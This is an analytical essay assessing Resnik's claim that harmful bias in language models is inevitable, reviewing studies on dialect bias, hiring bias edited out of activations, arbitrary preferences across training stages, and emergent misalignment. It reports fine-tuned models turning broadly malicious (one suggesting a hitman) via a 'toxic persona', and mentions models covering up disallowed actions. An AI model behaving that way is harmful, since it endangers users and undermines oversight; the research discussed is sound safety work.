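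Targeted training has had some success against dialect bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate tweets on twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to give each tweet in African American English the rating it had given the Standard American English version. When the model rated tweets one at a time, this reduced the difference in ratings for about half the traits but increased it for some others. The improvement was also unreliable when the model compared two tweets side by side, which is closer to how an employer ranks applicants.

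Kondapally and colleagues also complicate the history of overt and covert bias. In their tests, labelling the dialect often produced differences at least as large as leaving it unlabelled did. However, they named a dialect, while the overt test in 2024 named a race, and developers may have trained models to be careful about race but not dialect.

### What training on bad code changed

The other main piece of evidence is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers containing security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. When a user said they had had enough of their husband, one fine-tuned model suggested hiring a hitman. Resnik infers that the training spread an implicit message, "be harmful", through connections that pre-training had formed. He concludes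 that all attempts to steer a model work within what it learned in pre-training, "about which we have little clue".

On a rival reading, training on insecure code can affect advice about a marriage only if the model already encodes something that the two kinds of harm have in common. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they identify ten features that strongly control the bad behaviour. The most powerful, which they call the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. They think that pre-training teaches a model many characters and that fine-tuning on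 bad answers amplifies the nasty ones.

Wang and colleagues also reversed the misalignment with a little further training. About 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. Their method provided some of the visibility that Resnik says is missing, because it showed the toxic persona becoming more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, before behavioural tests detected anything. But they already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, and a developer checking for unknown biases would not.

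Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found comparable features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature made up to 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. To see where the features might come from, they searched a million web documents, which stood in for the models' undisclosed pre-training data. The features responded to stories about villains and domination. Training the models on those human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but training them on question-and-answer pairs that an LLM wrote from the same material did. The models seem to learn these characters from human text, but start acting like them because of something about the form of the later training.

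*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that different types of harmful response share a small set of parameters, and that these become separable from those behind useful abilities mainly after safety training.

Other researchers doubt that there is one general representation of harm. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared the internal directions associated with misalignment in models trained on different bad data. In an Olmo model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (a cosine similarity of 0.77), but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made its behaviour worse.

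The same study is also awkward for Resnik, because Li and colleagues could predict from the original model how the harm from narrow fine-tuning would spread, even though its effects were wide. They measured the distance between each test question and the fine-tuning data in the original model's representations. The closer the question was to the data, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice.

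All this work concerns blatant malice. A model that marks down an applicant for using African American English does not resemble a fictional villain, and none of these studies tested whether persona features also control ordinary prejudice. A general representation of harmfulness would therefore not be enough to answer Resnik unless the model also treated polite but unacceptable inferences as harmful, such as inferring from a party dress that its wearer is a nurse.

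### Which preferences survive post-training

Finding out when biases arise requires testing the same model at successive stages of training. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Deep and shallow biases in language models* with Olmo 3 7B, whose developers released a version from each stage. The researchers wrote 4,442 requests for an arbitrary choice, such as "Choose a random popular butterfly". They made each request 30 times directly and once in each of 30 everyday scenarios, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation.

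They count a model as having a bias if it gives the same answer in more than 65% of direct trials. They call the bias deep if this rate multiplied by the share of scenarios that produce the same answer exceeds 0.40, and shallow otherwise. The table shows the percentage of requests with each type of bias.

| Stage | Deep bias | Shallow bias |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After training on example answers | 10.8% | 25.0% |
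| After all post-training | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Deep biases stayed near their original level after post-training, while shallow ones, which depend on wording, nearly quintupled. In the model trained on example answers, the deepest biases also matched the pre-trained model's top answer 62% of the time, compared with 21% for the shallowest. These results support Resnik's view that post-training leaves much of the inherited structure in place, but they also show that it creates many biases that inheritance from human text doesn't directly explain.

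These preferences are arbitrary, and a model that always chooses the monarch butterfly harms nobody. Developers have no particular reason to train such preferences away, so their survival is weak evidence about biases that developers do target. When Vo and colleagues trained models further on varied answers, deep biases fell from 10.8% to 6.3% of requests and shallow ones from 25.0% to 14.7%. The researchers describe deep biases as harder to remove because the fall was smaller in percentage points, but the proportional falls were almost equal, at 42% and 41%. A system prompt optimised for variety did remove a smaller share of deep biases (15%) than of shallow ones (23%).

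### Editing race and gender inside a model

Both Resnik and his critics have difficulty explaining the evidence about hiring. Earlier studies had found that telling models to ignore race and gender could nearly eliminate bias in simple tests. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed this, then made the tests more realistic by adding a company's name, location and description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Even with the same anti-bias instructions, interview rates then differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the candidate's demographic group changed.

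Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. One would expect the opposite if models simply inherited old stereotypes. The bias remained when the researchers removed language about diversity from Meta's company description. Under Resnik's definition it is still harmful, because race and gender influence a decision they should not. But if Törnberg's suggestion of overcorrection is right, the models have this bias because of what developers did after pre-training, not because they are language models. It would also be a good example of the balloon effect, since trying to correct one bias would have produced its reverse.

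Karvonen and Marks then removed most of the bias by editing four open-weight models while they ran. For each attribute, they averaged the model's internal states over examples from two groups, such as Black and white people, and took the difference between the averages as a direction u. They replaced each internal state v with

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) · u

where ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along the direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. Every candidate therefore gets the same neutral value on that direction, while the rest of the state stays the same. They applied the edit for race and gender in every layer.

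The remaining differences in interview rates were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. The edit also worked when a résumé gave no name but mentioned an alumni group at a historically Black college, although the directions came from separate artificial examples. This is evidence against the idea that a bias suppressed in one form simply reappears in another. The researchers did not test dialect, where the bias is in the opposite direction.

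As with the methods that separated stereotypical from factual gender, people had to supply the norm. Karvonen and Marks decided in advance that race and gender should not affect hiring, provided examples of each group, and treated both attributes as binary. They did not address age, disability or other protected characteristics. Anyone who wanted to neutralise those would have to choose them and find their directions too.

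## The proposed redesign and the assumptions behind inevitability

Resnik would prefer developers to build systems that learn fewer harmful biases, rather than correct models after pre-training. He traces the problem to a theory of meaning that he thinks the field has taken too far.

### Two forms of the distributional hypothesis

The distributional hypothesis holds that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. Resnik distinguishes a strong form, in which meaning is nothing but distribution, from a moderate form, in which distribution is only part of what characterises meaning. He blames the strong form for bias in large language models, because pre-training optimises a model only for predicting text and gives definitions no special status.

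Resnik adds that the founders of the distributional approach did not hold its strong form. The linguist Zellig Harris, who formalised the approach in 1954, wrote of distributional relations that "correlate with some aspect of meaning", which implies that meaning is more than distribution. In an interview with Maryland Today, Resnik complains that developers threw out the idea that words have meanings "beyond just how they're used", and suggests giving meaning and factuality a "privileged status" in learning.

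However, developers can train a model on text alone without accepting the strong form. Astronomers study distant stars through the light they emit without believing that stars are nothing but light. Developers need only believe that a word's distribution is good enough evidence for learning its meaning, and the correlation Harris described gives them some reason to believe this. To show that they are wrong, Resnik has to show that the evidence is insufficient, which is the same premise disputed in the nurse example.

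### Standing and conveyed meaning

Resnik suggests starting with systems that distinguish standing meaning from conveyed meaning, terms he takes from the philosophers Emma Borg and Sarah Fisher. Standing meaning is a word's conventional meaning, which stays stable for long periods. Conveyed meaning is what the word communicates in a particular context. The standing meaning of "nurse" includes working in healthcare but not gender.

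Resnik conjectures that if a model's representations kept the two apart, developers might be able to enforce rules of the form "inferences about A must not rely on properties in category B". People would write these rules after open reasoning about norms. For example, a rule might forbid a system from using gender to judge an applicant's competence. The rule specifies what to remove from r_f(a) to obtain r_n(a), in the notation of Resnik's definition of harmful bias.

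His example of the distinction at work is a study of political language. Card, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Computational analysis of 140 years of US political speeches*, identified about 200,000 speeches on immigration among 17 million given in Congress since 1880. They wanted to detect dehumanising metaphors even when a speaker never used a word such as "vermin". They deleted each mention of immigrants, leaving a gap, and had a language model called BERT estimate which words would fit. For a sentence s and a category c, such as animals, cargo or disease, the score is

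score(c, s) = Σ Pr(t | s with the gap)

where the sum runs over all words t in the category. A sentence about the "herding" of people into stockades scores highly for animals. Three of the researchers also judged whether an animal word would be plausible in a sample of the gaps, and their ratings correlated with the model's log probabilities at 0.73. Over the past two decades, Republicans used such metaphors significantly more than Democrats, and speakers used them slightly more about Mexican immigrants than about European ones.

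In Resnik's terms, the standing meaning of "Mexican" includes being human and having a country of origin, while contexts that suggest vermin convey something else. But BERT is trained to predict words from their contexts, and Card and colleagues describe their method as based "purely on context". Their calculation cannot use the standing meaning of "Mexican" because they delete the word first. They supplied the missing knowledge themselves by choosing the categories and the words in them. Their success is evidence that people can use a distributional model to detect dehumanisation, but they did not build a model that separates standing meaning from what a context conveys, or test whether such a model would be less biased.

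The distinction also doesn't fit stereotypes well. The belief that nurses are women is neither part of what "nurse" means nor something a speaker conveys on a particular occasion. Separating out definitions also wouldn't solve the problem from the nurse example, where harmless blue clothing is grouped with party dresses.

Most of the proposal's effect would therefore come from the rules, and they may not require a redesign. Karvonen and Marks in effect enforced a rule of this form in ordinary LLMs when they edited race and gender out of hiring decisions. The best argument for Resnik's suggestion is that a model with more interpretable structure might make it easier to find category B for attributes that nobody has yet examined, but he offers it as a conjecture.

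### Separate modules for language and thought

Resnik also points to a proposal from cognitive science by Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023). Their paper, *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, distinguishes formal competence, knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from functional competence, using language to do things in the world. The human brain seems to separate the two, since some people who have lost nearly all language after a stroke can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. Mahowald and colleagues suggest that models would benefit from a similar separation, which developers could build in or encourage during training.

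Resnik reads functional competence as including normatively appropriate use, though he acknowledges that Mahowald and colleagues' proposal does not discuss this explicitly. The proposal draws the boundary between formal and functional competence in the wrong place for his purpose. It classes word meanings as formal and general world knowledge as functional, and one of its examples of world knowledge is that pumpkins are typically orange. Facts about nurses' work clothes and party dresses are of the same kind, so both would be classed as functional.

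The biological premise is also open to dispute. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that even if the two competences use different brain mechanisms, language and thought do not necessarily develop separately in a person.

Some separation between formal and functional mechanisms already arises in LLMs without being designed. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for circuits, the smallest parts of a network that can perform a task when the rest is disabled. They compared circuits for five formal and five functional tasks in five LLMs. Formal circuits overlapped little with functional circuits or with one another, so there was no single language module. Still, a circuit for one formal task performed other formal tasks better than functional ones.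 They did not study bias, and their results give no reason to think that this partial separation protects a model from it.

Resnik wants systems that learn from data but treat meaning and norms as being as important as distribution. He does not want to return to hand-built representations of meaning, definitions by necessary and sufficient conditions, or exhaustive catalogues of knowledge, all of which he says "failed in their way". He accepts that the systems he wants might be less useful for a time. He says his aim is to locate the problem, and he leaves the design to others, so there is nothing yet to test against existing methods.

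### How far the assumptions still hold

Resnik concedes in his closing discussion that his argument relies on assumptions about how developers make LLMs, and that his conclusions could change along with them. He names three:

- Developers pre-train a single general-purpose model on a single body of text.
- The text is a huge, essentially unselected sample of human writing.
- Pre-training includes no evidence other than text that could connect words to the world.

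The assumption of a general-purpose model still mostly holds. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says it has some models for specialised uses, but its main models are for general use. Specialisation alone would not remove bias, since a model trained on past hiring decisions would learn the prejudices of past recruiters. But specialisation would make the norms easier to state, because a model that only assesses loans makes one kind of decision.

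Describing training data as unselected human text is less accurate for current practice, because developers routinely filter web pages for quality and add model-written text. According to Anthropic, Claude produces example conversations, responses that reflect the company's stated values, and rankings of possible responses, all of which can help train later versions. Filtering for quality does little to remove prejudice in well-written prose or associations that build up through a series of innocent sentences. It could do harm if it removed writing by speakers of a stigmatised dialect but kept what other people write about them.

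Training on text written by models is a greater challenge to Resnik's argument. Models may reproduce their own biases in that text, but developers can ask them to explain which inferences are unacceptable and why. Training on these explanations rewards a model for predicting the distinction that Resnik thinks it cannot learn. Training also still uses large quantities of human text containing prejudice, as his broader argument assumes. The model-written text therefore weakens his claim that models have no basis for the distinction more than it weakens his claim that they will absorb some prejudice.

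The assumption that models learn only from text no longer holds for many leading systems. Google has trained its Gemini models on images, audio and video as well as text since the first version in 2023. Training on other media might help with false stereotypes if the added evidence contradicts them, but it will not help with statistically accurate ones, since most photographs of nurses, for example, also show women. Resnik cites a 2022 study by Yusuke Hirota and colleagues that warned of harmful stereotypes in datasets of questions about images.

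Developers have also made heavy use of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which Resnik does not discuss. For example, DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, was rewarded for correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems. This training moves a model away from imitating human text, but it does not target prejudice. No program can check whether it is acceptable to guess that a woman in a party dress is a nurse. Where an outcome can be checked, such as whether a borrower defaults, a reward for accuracy would encourage a model to use race whenever race improved its predictions.

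### Objections about people, harm and obviousness

Some of Resnik's early readers objected that people are biased too. He replies that we do not excuse a colleague's racism because the colleague is productive, and that a model's bias, unlike a person's, is part of a design that someone can change. He also argues that we understand human bias better. Many Black parents in the United States prepare their children for encounters with the police because they know what to expect, and medicine has decades of research on errors of judgment. We have no comparable experience with LLMs.

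That last reply leaves out an advantage of machines. People may have more experience of human bias, but they can run much better experiments on a model. Researchers can give a model the same résumé thousands of times with only the name changed, then alter its internal states and try again, which nobody can do with a human recruiter.

Another objection is that there is little evidence that LLM bias harms anyone outside the laboratory. Resnik found few systematic studies of such harm and concedes that the objection is fair. He answers that other industries do not wait for such proof. A drug that shows signs of harm in laboratory studies or trials may be delayed or abandoned, and even a toaster oven sold at Walmart carries a safety label. He also lists real harms from LLMs, including fake legal citations and dangerous advice to people with eating disorders, but admits that these are not strictly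 examples of bias.

The comparison with drugs is a good argument for testing models before release, but it does not support the claim that bias is inevitable. It also makes the quality of the laboratory tests more important. The hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks showed that a simple test can miss a bias that a more realistic one reveals.

Other readers thought the paper's claim was obvious. In their view, nobody, human or machine, can judge from a neutral standpoint, so RLHF swaps one set of biases for another. Resnik is sympathetic to this view and agrees that developers should work with other disciplines and state their normative reasoning openly. But if no standpoint is neutral, the people who write rules for a redesigned system will not be neutral either. His proposal could make their choices easier to see and dispute, which is a smaller benefit than removing bias.

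### A problem of society or of design

In his conclusion, Resnik calls harmful bias "society-complete", adapting the computer science terms "NP-complete" and "AI-complete". An efficient solution to any NP-complete problem would yield efficient solutions to a vast class of others, and solving an AI-complete problem requires solving artificial intelligence as a whole. By analogy, we cannot solve a society-complete problem without solving the problems of society. Yet in his reply about human bias, Resnik writes that LLM bias "does not have to be Society-complete" because designs can change.

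The two statements are compatible because engineers might build a system that copies less of society's prejudice even though they cannot remove that prejudice from society. Some tension remains, because engineers would still have to know which inferences to block. People disagree about that, as Language Log readers did about police stops, and a new architecture would not settle the disagreement.

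Resnik does not expect developers to attempt such a redesign soon, and he told Maryland Today that fundamental changes were not very likely given the money invested in the current approach. In the paper, he explains that research normally alternates between exploring new ideas and exploiting successful ones. Only a few very rich organisations can afford to train large models from scratch, so other researchers have to accept those organisations' assumptions, and the field keeps exploiting the current approach instead of exploring new ones. He still sees asking the hard questions as his task as an academic.

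### Understanding mechanisms and explaining norms

Resnik says that test results should not be enough to convince us that a model is free of harmful bias. Doctors who try a new immunotherapy know that it works through the immune system, so they know to watch for autoimmune reactions. Without similar knowledge of how LLMs work, he expects an endless cycle of fixing one problem and then finding another.

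Developers now share Resnik's distrust of tests that examine only outputs, but have become less ambitious about explaining models fully. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding how neural networks work. It now favours research likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes monitoring their internal activity more important. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

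This makes the complete transparency that would best satisfy Resnik look more distant. But his own medical example requires much less, since doctors do not fully understand the immune system and know only enough to predict where a treatment might go wrong. Partial tools could provide similar knowledge about bias if researchers used them to study it, but the work Lindsey describes concentrates on misaligned behaviour such as hacking and attempts to cover up disallowed actions.

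Resnik's demand for explicit normative reasoning has been echoed more directly. He criticised developers for relying on informal attempts to "gather a thoughtful set of principles", quoting Anthropic's 2023 constitution, a document the company used to train Claude. Nolan (2026) describes it as a list of principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response. Anthropic had some basis for its selection. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told VentureBeat that the company had favoured sources with broad agreement, like the UN's human rights declaration. Anthropic (2023) also used public input to draw up an alternative constitution of 75 principles.

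Anthropic replaced the list in January 2026 with a long document that explains its reasons. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) argue that rules imposed without explanation tend to generalise worse than judgment combined with a few well-understood rules. For example, if developers trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, it might learn more generally to protect itself at the user's expense. This partly provides the openness Resnik asked for, but the authors still work mainly within one company, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not match the document.

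The new constitution also relies on the assumption, which Resnik would reject, that a language model can learn from text which considerations should guide a decision. Anthropic explains the norms in ordinary prose and trains the model on them, rather than building a separate place for norms into the model's architecture.
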